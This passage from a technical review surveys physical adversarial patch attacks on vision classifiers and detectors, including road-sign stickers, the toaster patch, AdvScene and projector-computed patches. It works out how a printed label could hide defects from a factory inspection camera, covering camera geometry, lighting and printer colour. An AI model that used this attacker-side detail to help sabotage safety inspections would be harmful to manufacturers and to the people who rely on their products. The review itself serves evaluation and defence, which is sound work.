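The microwave and the mug are the objects in the 2017 experiments most like goods on a production line, and the camera's distances from the mug were similar to those used in close-up inspection. However, Inception-v3 had to identify the object, whereas an inspection model has to find a defect, such as a chip in the mug's rim.

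### How much 14 views can settle

Ten successes in 14 views leave a wide range of possible success rates. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, recommends the Wilson interval for small samples, because the more common formula shrinks to zero width when every trial succeeds. For an observed rate p in n trials, the interval is:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

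With p = 10/14, n = 14 and z = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval for the sticker's success rate in such views runs from about 45% to 88%. For the microwave's 9 out of 10, the interval is about 60% to 98%, and even 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of 80%.

These intervals are still too narrow. The formula assumes independent trials, as the derivation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) makes explicit, but the 14 views all show one mug with one sticker. If the average correlation between views were 0.2, a modest figure chosen for illustration, the 14 views would carry about as much information as four independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 27% to 94%. The views also cannot show how much success varies between prints, because they all show the same print.

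The overall success rate of 71.4% is also the wrong summary for a fixed camera. This sticker would probably work nearly every time on a line that photographs every mug from 12 inches and fail nearly every time on a line that does so from 32 inches. A manufacturer testing its own station would learn more by photographing 50 different stickered parts in the station's real view than by photographing one part in 50 views.

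### Crops, light and unknown models

Eykholt and colleagues got these results on hand-cropped pictures. They later tested the abstract stickers with partly random crops that always contained most or all of the sign. The average targeted success rate fell to 70% against LISA-CNN and 60% against GTSRB-CNN, although the models still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The targeted rates are the ones that matter for an attacker who needs the answer "good".

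The researchers did not control ambient light in the road-sign experiments, and it ranged from indoor lighting to daylight. This variety makes the results more convincing for roads, but it mixes the effects of light with those of position. They left attacks on an unknown model as an open question.

### The toaster sticker

Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a widely used image classifier, returned "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put their printed sticker on the table and photographed it again, VGG16 returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. The banana was still in full view, so this experiment is closer than the stop sign stickers to the case of a label beside an uncovered scratch.

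VGG16 was one of five networks they had used together to compute the sticker, so this was a white-box attack. They also computed patches for single networks and tested each patch digitally on the network it was made for. For each patch size, a program pasted the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen photographs. With 400 independent photographs, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points either way, far smaller than for the 14 views of the mug.

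An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective than the computed patches, so the patches did not work just by showing the model something like a toaster. A test on manufactured parts needs a similar control, such as an ordinary batch label of the same size in the same place. Without one, an engineer could credit the pattern with an effect that any unfamiliar label would have.

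Brown and colleagues also disguised patches by keeping them close to a tie-dye pattern and cutting them into the shape of a peace sign. The disguised patches kept much of their effectiveness. The same technique could in principle disguise a patch as a company logo or a batch label, but a design with less freedom in its colours and shapes would probably need to be larger.

The physical evidence is much more limited than the digital evidence, consisting of the photograph, a video and a brief trial with a phone app that ran an unknown model. Brown and colleagues did not measure a physical success rate or optimise the sticker for printable colours. They included a copy for readers to print and advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright. A labelling machine can easily place it within that range on a part in a fixture, but a loose part on a conveyor may lie at any angle.

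They expected a different result from object detectors, which find and label each object in a picture separately. They wrote that a detector would probably label the sticker as a toaster and label the rest of the picture as usual. If that is right, such a sticker would not stop a detector-type inspection model from outlining a scratch elsewhere on the part.

### The dispute over detectors

In July 2017, while these experiments were under way, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks were not much of a threat to cars. They printed altered pictures of stop signs and showed them to YOLO, a fast object detector. With one of their three attack methods, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs from half a metre away, compared with 65% of the clean ones. From 1.5 metres it found 27% of the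 altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack caused almost none of the missed detections at that distance.

They also drove towards printed signs with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one recording, it labelled a sign as a sports ball for two frames and then identified it correctly. They concluded that a car taking a majority vote over many frames would still recognise the sign.

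These results apply to patterns that were each computed from a single picture, without averaging over views. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack was partly optimised to change parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. Distance did not always weaken the patterns, since one set computed against a sign classifier worked better from 1.5 metres than from half a metre.

After Eykholt and colleagues released their signs, the Illinois group ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones, as Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They gave several reasons why success against a classifier might not carry over to a detector:

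- Cropping closely to the sign and resizing the result removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the pattern never has to cope with them.
- Detectors place their boxes imprecisely, so a pattern would have to work at many positions within the box.
- The classifiers received only 32 by 32 pixels, which may leave fewer pixels for an attacker to change, whereas each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64.
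- A detector can also use the surroundings of the sign, which the crop cuts away.

The objection about cropping is strong for cars, which have to find a sign in a whole street scene, but much weaker for factories. Lu and colleagues wrote that no application needs a classifier for closely cropped road signs, but many inspection stations crop a part at a known position, resize the picture and classify it. The hand-cropped tests therefore model such a station better than they model a car.

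Their test also changed two things at once. Eykholt and colleagues had computed the patterns on the signs against two small classifiers, so the detectors were both a different kind of model and models the attackers had never used. The result could mean either that detectors are harder to fool or that the patterns did not transfer. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

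### The reply and later tests

That changed in December 2017, when three members of the Illinois group made printed stop signs that fooled Faster R-CNN in some conditions. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported that only their most heavily altered sign had a clear effect. The detector found it in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for a smaller ordinary sign nearby. It found their two less altered signs in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for the ordinary signs. When they confined the changes to a small region, as a sticker would, the attack worked only occasionally on stop signs and never on faces, even in digital images.

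Eykholt and colleagues had more success with stickers. They announced the result the same month in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) and published the method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They changed RP2 in three ways:

1. A new loss takes the highest probability of a stop sign in any of the boxes that the detector considers. YOLO v2 considers 1,805 of them, five for each cell of a 19 by 19 grid. Lowering only the average would not be enough, since a single confident box reveals the sign.
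2. The program moves and rotates the sign at random during the optimisation. Their first patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the picture.
3. A penalty on total variation replaces the penalty on the size of the change, which made the patterns work from farther away.

They filmed the altered signs for several seconds at a time, starting 30 feet away, and counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign:

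| Change to the stop sign | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

They had computed the patterns against YOLO v2, so the figures for Faster R-CNN are for a model they had not used to make the patterns. Each percentage comes from 209 to 249 frames, but neighbouring frames of a short video are nearly identical, so the figures are much less precise than they would be with that many independent frames. The stickers worked especially poorly when part of the sign was out of the frame. Poor light, long distances and sharp angles also made the patterns fail by hiding their detail.

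Eykholt and colleagues also made a sticker that caused YOLO v2 to detect stop signs where there were none. When they put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall, the model detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They called this result preliminary. The equivalent on an inspection line would be a label that makes the model detect a defect on a good part.

The exchange showed that printed stickers can hide an object from a detector if the attacker computes them for that detector and for changing positions. Lu and colleagues were right that the classifier results did not show this, and detectors still recognised the original signs. Neither side tested a complete car. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues noted in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017) that the detectors did recognise the sign from about 3 to 4 feet away, but argued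 that this would be too late for a car to react.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the RP2 sticker attack and got a success rate of 60.5%, close to the original 63.5%. They then tried RP2 and two other attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 had no effect. One of the two that worked was an RP2 attack on a stop sign, which succeeded in all three runs on one car. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even after detecting it for as little as one second, so an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the car's approach.

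A station that rejects a part after a detection in any one frame is also hard to fool. If a scratch shows in ten frames and a patch has an independent 85% chance of hiding it in each, the part gets through only about 20% of the time. Frames of the same part are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher, and a test has to count the parts that get through rather than the frames in which the patch works.

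Older attacks can still fool individual models. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test car approaching a stop sign printed with a pattern from ShapeShifter, a 2018 attack. The car's object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model on the car, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, found it at both distances.

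## Measurements of viewpoint and distance

The 2017 experiments photographed each object from 10 to 15 positions, too few to show where a patch stops working. Researchers have since tested patches from hundreds of positions, with real cameras and in software. On a production line the camera hardly moves relative to the part, so the most important results are how well a patch works from the position the attacker planned for and how quickly it fails from a second camera's position.

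### The geometry of a flat patch

A flat patch looks narrower as it turns away from the camera, an effect called foreshortening. At an angle t, its width in the picture is cos(t) times its head-on width, and its height is unchanged. A patch that is 40 pixels wide head-on is about 28 pixels wide at 45 degrees, 20 at 60 degrees, 14 at 70 and 7 at 80. It loses about 5 pixels of width over the first 30 degrees and about 15 over the next 30.

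Distance shrinks the patch in both directions. If f is the focal length of the camera in pixels, W the real width of the patch and Z its distance, then:

width in pixels = f · W · cos(t) / Z

Doubling the distance between the camera and the patch reduces the patch's pixel count to a quarter, and tilting the patch 60 degrees away from facing the camera reduces it to half. Rotating the patch in its own plane doesn't change the count.

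A turned patch close to the camera also changes shape, because its near edge looks larger than its far edge. If a patch 10 centimetres wide is turned by 60 degrees with its centre 30 centimetres from the lens, the near edge looks about 34% taller than the far one. At 3 metres the difference is only 3%. Many inspection cameras work at close range, so a simulation that only squeezes the pattern sideways would not match their images.

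In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) isolated the effect of geometry by warping patches in software and pasting them into photographs. They used full knowledge of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to make patches against it for 15 target classes, and tested each angle on 320 photographs. Success fell steeply at about 60 degrees, and by 70 degrees almost every patch had stopped working, even those optimised for turns of up to 60 degrees.

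Optimising for wider angles helped below that limit. For the five easiest target classes, patches made only for the head-on view had an average success rate of 34% over 180 degrees of turn, while patches made for turns of up to 60 degrees either way averaged 52%. These averages are equivalent to a patch that always works up to a certain angle from head-on and never beyond it, with that angle rising from 31 to 47 degrees. For the five hardest classes, the average rose only from 6% to 7%.

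Patches made only for the upright position worked almost every time when upright, except for the hardest classes, but failed as soon as they were rotated in-plane. For the middle five classes, patches made for every in-plane rotation worked at every angle, but only 40% to 80% of the time. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, had found the same loss of peak strength in earlier work at the same laboratory and called it a "jack-of-all-trades, master of none" problem. An attacker can avoid this loss if the label always arrives upright in a fixture.

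### Photographs, pasted patches and simulators

The most direct way to measure a patch's effect is to print it and photograph it. In *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), 20 volunteers took 1,011 phone pictures of 60 printed patches in public places. The patches were designed to make an object detector report something that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Patches made for the detector Faster R-CNN caused false detections of the chosen object in 50% of digital tests but only 17% of photographs. For RetinaNet, another detector, the rates were 39% and 3%.

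Much of this drop may come from patch size, since the patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture in the digital tests but generally about 2% in the photographs. Among Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than 10% of the picture, the printed ones did better than the digital ones, at 15% against 7%. For RetinaNet, the printed ones did worse, at 1% against 5%. The overall gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much printing and viewing angle reduce a patch's effectiveness.

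The photographs also provide little evidence about steep angles, since annotators, judging by eye, put only 1.5% of them beyond 45 degrees. The Faster R-CNN patches made the detector report the chosen object in 21% of near head-on views, 16% of views between 5 and 45 degrees, and none of the nine steeper views. Nine views are too few to show at what angle the patches stop working.

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues added patches to real photographs in software. Their benchmark contains 14,651 road signs from street scenes. For each sign, a program estimates the tilt and lighting and draws the patch to match. They checked the method on 44 pairs of photographs of signs with and without a real patch. A full perspective warp placed the patch's corners with an average error of 1.13, compared with 1.72 for only moving and scaling the patch.

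The study also included a simpler, commonly used test, in which one synthetic picture of each sign was pasted onto varied backgrounds. A patch 10 inches square fooled three undefended detectors 57% to 89% of the time in the simple test and 28% to 39% of the time on the real signs. The simple test also misranked the types of sign by how easy they were to attack. Lighting affected the results more than perspective did. The benchmark cannot show how a patch's effect on a given sign changes as the camera moves, because each photograph fixes the camera's position.

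In CARLA, an open driving simulator, researchers can put the camera anywhere and repeat a test exactly, but the streets and textures are handmade and don't match any particular place. That mismatch might matter less in a factory, where staff have drawings of the parts and know where the cameras are.

### A patch in a reconstructed scene

In May 2026, Xiaoyong Yuan and Lan Zhang of Clemson University released *AdvScene*, which reconstructs a real scene from ordinary photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting. This method represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs and can draw it from new positions. Yuan and Zhang compute a patch from a single camera position, the anchor view, then fix it to the reconstructed object and leave it unchanged while the software moves the camera.

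The result is an operational envelope, the range of viewing conditions in which the fixed patch still works:

E = { θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1 }

Here θ is one viewing condition (the camera's direction, position and zoom), Θ is the set of conditions tested, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Fixing the patch to the object is the difficult step, because only the anchor picture shows the patch. A pattern floating in front of the object could look right from the anchor view but wrong from everywhere else. The program therefore recolours blobs that already lie on the surface, adds smaller ones for fine detail, and keeps these smaller blobs close to a plane fitted to the surface. It also compares the new scene with clean pictures taken from other positions and penalises changes outside the patch.

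To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and attached them to seven real objects: three road signs, a binder, a laptop, an envelope and a book. They took an average of about 305 pictures of each object, estimated the camera's position for each picture, and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same position. They attacked a Vision Transformer, a common type of image classifier, and designed each attack with full knowledge of the model to produce a chosen wrong answer. For comparison, they also used the usual shortcut of transforming the flat patch in software and pasting it onto clean renderings.

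| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0 to 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15 to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | 0 to 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15 to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
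| Over 3 m | 0 to 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15 to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

At distances within one metre, the printed patches went from working most of the time to almost never working as the angle grew. The lowest success rate, 0.19%, must be based on more than 500 photographs, about a quarter of the total, because even one success in 500 would give a rate of 0.2%.

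Between one and three metres, however, the printed patches worked best at the steepest angles, so the angle alone does not determine whether a patch works. Foreshortening cannot explain this result, since a patch at the same angle has fewer pixels at two metres than at half a metre. The mix of objects may contribute, because the published rates pool all seven objects, and one group may consist mostly of pictures of a sign and another mostly of a book. The anchor view may matter too, because a patch made from an oblique position should work best from near that position.

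The pasted patches greatly overestimated the success of printed ones in the close, steep group, where they succeeded 59.85% of the time and the printed ones almost never did. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to pasting, which can preserve the front-facing look that a real patch loses when it turns away. They define agreement as 100% minus the difference between two success rates. For pasted patches, agreement over all the pictures is high, at 93.54%, because overestimates in some groups cancel underestimates in others, even though the average error across the eight groups, counting each equally, is 19 percentage points.

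The same cancellation makes the reconstructed scenes look more accurate than they are. Their overall agreement is 99.30%, but their average error across the groups is 6 points. Most of that error comes from beyond three metres, where the reconstruction overestimated success by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang therefore draw their main conclusions from nearer views, and inspection cameras usually work at those distances.

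If an engineer tested a station by pasting patches into stored pictures, and the errors were like those in the table, the test would overestimate the danger by 60 points at a steeply angled camera and underestimate it by 13 points at the main, head-on camera.

### What widens the envelope

Yuan and Zhang ran larger tests entirely in software, on 59 reconstructed scenes of everyday objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs. For each scene, they varied nine properties of the view one at a time and rendered 2,457 pictures. Targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view and declined quickly away from it. Rolling the camera mattered less than other changes, as the geometry suggests. Attacks that only had to hide an object or cause any wrong answer worked over a wider range of views, but that advantage may not carry over to a model that reports only "good" or "defective".

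They also compared ways of making the patch, using targeted attacks on the everyday objects:

| What they varied | Settings | Effect on the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of EOT, the averaging over simulated views | None | Almost no success away from the anchor view |
| | Rotations up to 5°, scale changes up to 5% | Slightly wider |
| | Rotations up to 20°, scales from 0.7 to 1.25 | Much wider |
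| | Rotations up to 30°, scales from 0.6 to 1.4 | No consistent further gain |
| Type of EOT | Geometric changes only | Nearly as wide as full EOT in angle, somewhat narrower in distance |
| | Blur, noise and compression only | Close to zero in most views |
| | Lower camera resolution only | Close to zero in most views |
| Non-printability weight | 0 to 0.5 | Almost none |
| Total variation weight | 0 to 5 | Small gains near the anchor view |
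| Penalty on the size of the changes | None to high | Almost none |
| Area of the patch | Several sizes | Larger patches succeeded more often but failed at similar angles and distances |
| Shape of the patch | Round or square | Almost none |

The geometric transformations in EOT accounted for the difference because they move, turn and squeeze the pattern during optimisation, as a change of viewpoint does. Blur and noise degrade the image but leave the pattern in the same place.

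The non-printability result needs more careful interpretation because these tests involved no printer. They showed that restricting the patch's colours weakened the attack very little, but they could not measure how much the restriction helps the attacker when the patch is printed.

A patch that Yuan and Zhang made for an object in one scene also failed on objects of the same kind in other scenes. A patch made for one book was hardly better on other books than no patch at all. Parts on a production line are far more alike than two books, and the background stays the same, so this limit would probably matter less to someone attacking a single station, but it would matter if they reused the patch at another plant with a different fixture.

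### Other printed tests from 2026

In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested a printed border around a car's number plate against an open-source plate reader. They photographed the plate with a phone from a grid of positions 5 to 50 feet away and up to 20 feet to either side, and used a drone to vary the height as well. The border reduced correct readings by 49.2% overall and by 60.0% in full sunlight. A second border, designed to make the system read one particular false number, succeeded in 13.8% of pictures.

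They found almost no relationship between viewing angle and the reader's output, about as much as chance would produce. This seems to conflict with the steep losses in *AdvScene* and *Patch Attack Invariance*, but by trigonometry only 12 of the grid's 90 positions lie more than 45 degrees to the side. The plate reader also failed often at long range even without a border, which makes the effect of angle harder to see.

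Their results on smoothness differ more sharply from those of Yuan and Zhang. In digital tests, removing the total variation penalty nearly doubled the number of correct readings under the attack with no chosen false number, and made the attack with a chosen false number fail almost completely. Removing perspective from the training weakened the first attack by a similar amount and cut successes in the second by 70.4%.

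Both studies therefore found that geometric training matters, but only Kalidasu and Ganapathy found that smoothness does. One possible reason is that Yuan and Zhang kept blur, noise and compression in their EOT while they varied the smoothness penalty, and those changes already discourage patterns that depend on fine detail. Kalidasu and Ganapathy trained on only 240 pictures and simulated only perspective and darkening, so the penalty may have made more difference.

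Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested a patch 24 centimetres square that a person wore in front of a camera. They ran 20 trials at each combination of distance (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and angle (head-on and 30 degrees to either side). The patch worked best head-on, and better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. A patch covers more pixels when it is closer, but it can also appear larger than the sizes the attacker prepared for. Success rates based on 20 trials are very uncertain, since 16 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

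Two studies of cars seen from above show that digital tests can be poor predictors of physical results. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports that strips laid around a car reduced a detector's confidence by 85.51% in software, compared with 72.59% for a patch on the roof. When the patches were printed and viewed from about 40 metres up, the roof patch worked better. With the cars parked in sunlight, it cut the confidence to 25% and 29% of its normal level in two sets of recordings, while the strips cut it to 43% and 75%. The strips were 20 centimetres wide and the roof patch 84, so the strips had fewer pixels to lose. The most dangerous position for a label in software may therefore not be the most dangerous one on the part.

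Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from their printed roof patches, but their test could only rule out success rates above 13.3%. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the result is compatible both with patches that fail in print and with patches that succeed at the predicted rate.

### One fixed camera

None of these experiments took place at an inspection station, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. A fixed camera and a good fixture keep every picture close to the anchor view, where patches work best. If the camera is 300 millimetres from the part, and the fixture repeats the part's height to within 0.5 millimetres and its angle to within 1 degree, a label 40 pixels wide varies in width by less than a tenth of a pixel. If the camera points straight down at a tray of parts, flat labels at the same height also appear the same size and shape anywhere in the tray,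 apart from lens distortion.

Sideways errors are a bigger problem for the attacker. If a label 10 millimetres wide spans the 40 pixels, placing it half a millimetre to one side shifts the pattern by 2 pixels. The squares that Karmon and colleagues computed for one exact position failed when shifted by a single pixel, so an attacker would still have to average over small shifts when computing the pattern.

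The best estimate from *AdvScene* of a patch's success rate with a close, nearly head-on camera is 62.57%. The true rate at an inspection station could be higher, because the view would vary less than it did in those pictures. It could also be much lower, because the model in that experiment identified objects, and hiding a scratch with a patch may be harder than causing an object to be misidentified.

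### Several cameras or a turning part

The close-range rates from *AdvScene* illustrate how much each extra camera costs the attacker at a station that rejects a part after a detection in any one view. Imagine one camera facing the label, a second at 30 degrees and a third at 60 degrees. If success in each view were independent of success in the others, the chance of fooling the first two would be:

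0.6257 × 0.3022 = 0.189, or about 19%

The chance of fooling all three would be:

0.6257 × 0.3022 × 0.0019 = 0.00036, or about 0.04%

The views would not be independent, because every camera photographs the same print on the same part and the same model may process all the images. Print quality would tend to help or hurt a patch in several views at once. Without assuming independence, the chance of success in every view can be anything from zero to the lowest success rate for any single view. The maximum is therefore 30.22% for two cameras and 0.19% for three.

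Even these maximums apply only to a patch made for one anchor view. An attacker who knows where the cameras are can optimise the patch for every position. The patch does not have to work at the angles in between, so three fixed cameras are an easier target than a camera that moves freely over the same range. The patch may be weaker in each view, as happened with in-plane rotation. The 66.89% success rate beyond 45 degrees at one to three metres shows that a steep view alone does not prevent an attack, although tests by Lennon and colleagues suggest that a flat patch is unlikely to work beyond about 70 degrees.

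A camera at such a steep angle may miss a scratch on the same flat surface as the label, even with no patch present, because foreshortening affects both. At 80 degrees, the scratch keeps only 17% of its extent in the direction of the turn. An extra view helps only if the model can still find the defect from there. Engineers can check this by running scratched parts without labels and recording how often the model finds the scratch from each camera.

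A single camera captures many such views of a turning part. The Bosch station for injector needles stops every 20 degrees, so a scratch visible up to 60 degrees either side of head-on appears in seven frames from each camera that covers it. A label next to the scratch would have to work in all seven frames, and it would also curve around the needle.

An extra camera helps a saboteur, who needs only one false detection. Again assuming independence and the same two illustrative rates, the chance of fooling at least one camera is 74%, compared with 63% for the head-on camera alone.

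## Measurements of lighting, colour and printing

At a fixed inspection station, a patch's shape hardly varies in the image, but the printer, lamp, surface and camera all change its colours between the digital file and the model's input. Two recent studies measured this effect on everyday objects, mostly indoors. One, from Graz University of Technology, put printed patches under a coloured lamp, and the other computed patches using a projector and a real camera. Their results apply only partly to factories, because engineers choose inspection lighting to bring out defects, and ink can look very different under it.

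### From the file to the model

For each colour channel k (red, green or blue), the signal that a camera records from one point of a patch is:

s_k = e · Σ over wavelengths λ of L(λ) · R(λ) · Q_k(λ)

Here e is the exposure, L is the lamp's output at each wavelength, R is the share of that light that the printed surface reflects towards the lens, and Q_k is the sensitivity of channel k. Someone who can only attach a label controls just R, within the range of the printer's inks. If the lamp emits no light at some wavelength, the ink's reflectance at that wavelength does not affect the exposure.

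| Step | What the pattern loses | Can the optimisation allow for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Printer's gamut, the range of colours it can produce | The most vivid colours | Yes, after measuring a printed colour chart |
| Ink and the material under it | Pale tones, which take on the material's colour, and fine detail where ink spreads | Yes, after a test print on the same material |
| Illumination | Differences between inks at wavelengths the lamp lacks | Yes, if the lamp is known and fixed |
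| Reflection | Contrast, because glare adds light to every colour | Partly, since glare depends on the exact angle and finish |
| Sensor | Anything too bright to record, and fine colour detail, because most colour sensors measure one colour per pixel | Yes for a known exposure, but noise only on average |
| White balance, which rescales the channels so that white looks white | Little, but colours shift, and automatic settings can shift them differently in each picture | Yes, if the setting is fixed |
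| Compression | Fine colour detail, since JPEG files often store colour at half the resolution in each direction | Yes, by compressing the simulated views |

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) criticises earlier physical attacks for assuming that the optics, sensor and in-camera processing leave the pattern intact. It describes attacks that target one type of camera by exploiting slight differences in how cameras process images. A patch tuned with a phone camera may therefore fail with an industrial camera.

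### How far printed colours depart from the file

Shrestha and colleagues measured how much printing changed the 216 colours on a chart. Half of the printed colours differed from those in the file by more than 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and one in twenty differed by more than 24.9. The average chroma, a measure of how vivid a colour is, fell by 46%.

These duller colours did not consistently weaken the attack in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues compared patches limited to the measured colours with patches limited to an evenly spaced set of colours, running each optimisation three times. Patches in the measured colours were more effective against three of six models that outline objects, by up to 12 percentage points. They were less effective against a model that takes text prompts and against two of four object detectors.

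Tests of further patches showed that neither the vividness of the colours nor their number explained the difference. When sets of colours matched in number, lightness and vividness but differed in hue, success rates ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. A printer's limits therefore matter mainly because they restrict which hues it can produce, and an attacker can identify those hues with one test print. Penalising unprintable colours helps in making a patch but, as *AdvScene* points out, does not by itself determine how to evaluate one.

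*TRAP* (2026), which concerns patches against models that control robots, accounts for the printer, light and camera in one step. A small neural network learns from a photograph of a printed colour board how each colour in the file will appear in the camera's image. The optimisation then applies that prediction to the patch. To use this method on an inspection line, an attacker would need a photograph of the board taken inside the station, which the manufacturer's own engineers could get in minutes.

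### Real coloured light and simulated coloured light

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested two patches designed by other researchers. One was meant to suppress detections by YOLOv3 from anywhere in the scene, and the other had to overlap the object it was hiding from YOLOv5. They printed both on regular paper and placed them in a fixed indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They lit the scene with a colour-changing bulb and photographed it using a webcam with a fixed exposure. They then tried to reproduce each physical change in software.

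The measure used for the first patch was mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how well the detector finds the objects. A lower mAP means a more effective patch.

| What they varied | Printed patch | Patch in software |
|---|---|---|
| Size, up to 30% of the picture's width | Larger patches worked better | Same trend, with a stronger effect |
| Tilt away from the camera | Worked up to about 40° | Worked up to about 40°, with a stronger effect |
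| Rotation in its own plane | Failed beyond about 20° | Failed beyond about 20° |
| Brightness, from 4 to 61 lux | Failed once the picture overexposed; dimming made little difference | Worked at every brightness |
| Hue | Failed under light from blue to magenta (200° to 300° on the colour wheel) | Only slight disturbances, between 150° and 200° |

The patch's position also mattered. In software, the first patch stopped affecting detection of the tennis racket when its edge was more than about 400 pixels away. The second patch, which overlapped its target, cut the detector's average confidence from 0.78 to 0 for the cup and from 0.67 to 0 for the bottle, but only from 0.81 to 0.51 for the plant.

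Size and angle thus had similar effects in software and in the real tests, but light did not. For one colour of light, Schack and colleagues trained a small network to find the software settings that best matched the real picture. The patch reduced the mAP to 0.14 in the software version, but the mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp. They describe the patch as effective in the software version but not under the lamp.

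A simple calculation shows why shifting the hue in software and changing the lamp can have such different effects. A red cell with channel values (200, 30, 30) and a green cell with values (30, 160, 50) are 215 levels apart, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Shifting the hue in software by 240 degrees only reorders the channels, giving (30, 30, 200) and (160, 50, 30), which are still 215 levels apart. If a blue lamp gives out only 5% as much red light and 10% as much green light as blue, the original cells become (10, 3, 30) and (1.5, 16, 50). These are just 25 levels apart, so most of the pattern's contrast is gone.

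The experiment does not isolate this cause. The matching network had only 28 pictures, and its settings did not fully reproduce the lamp's effect, so part of the gap may come from a poor match. Schack and colleagues also suggest that the patch's training pictures contained few red or violet scenes. An attacker who expects coloured light can include it when optimising the patch, as *SwitchPatch* (2025) does by varying the light's strength at random.

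Other tests of printed patches also found that bright light can weaken them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that patches for hiding people became less effective as the light increased through five levels. However, its 540 pictures covered 30 patches, so each patch had only about 18 pictures for all the combinations of light, distance and angle. Changes in light do not always stop a patch. In one street test in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, a printed roof patch kept the detector's confidence at 20% to 34% of normal across different vehicles, lighting conditions and states of motion.

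An inspection lamp rarely changes colour, so an attacker who knows the lamp avoids most of this problem. An engineer who tests patches only by recolouring stored pictures still faces it, because a patch that works in the simulation may fail under the real lamp.

### Computing a patch through the real camera

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, first measured how much effectiveness patches lose when printed. They used a software library's default settings to attack two detectors and printed the patches on a professional press costing about $35,000. The detectors' average confidence in the target objects was 0.97 with no patch, 0.66 with the patch added in software and 0.90 with the printed patch.

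They also found that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed versions. That figure is weak evidence about printing because it counts even the smallest difference. Two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78.26% of their pixels.

An alternative method, PAPLA, develops the pattern on the real object instead of in simulation. A projector shines the current pattern onto the object, a camera photographs it, and the attack program uses the photograph to update the pattern. The loop repeats until the detector's confidence is low enough. Because the pattern is projected rather than printed, there are no printer errors, and every photograph already includes the effects of the lamp, surface and camera.

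The journal version of the paper (December 2025) gives average confidences over ten runs. The camera had two lenses side by side, and the last column takes the higher of their two scores:

| Attack and detector | Object | Printed patch | Projected patch, one lens | Projected patch, both lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch, YOLOv3 | Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| DPatch, YOLOv3 | Model car | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
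| DPatch, YOLOv3 | Potted plant | 0.99 | 0 | 0.04 |
| DPatch, YOLOv3 | Cup | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| NAP, Faster R-CNN | Model car | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
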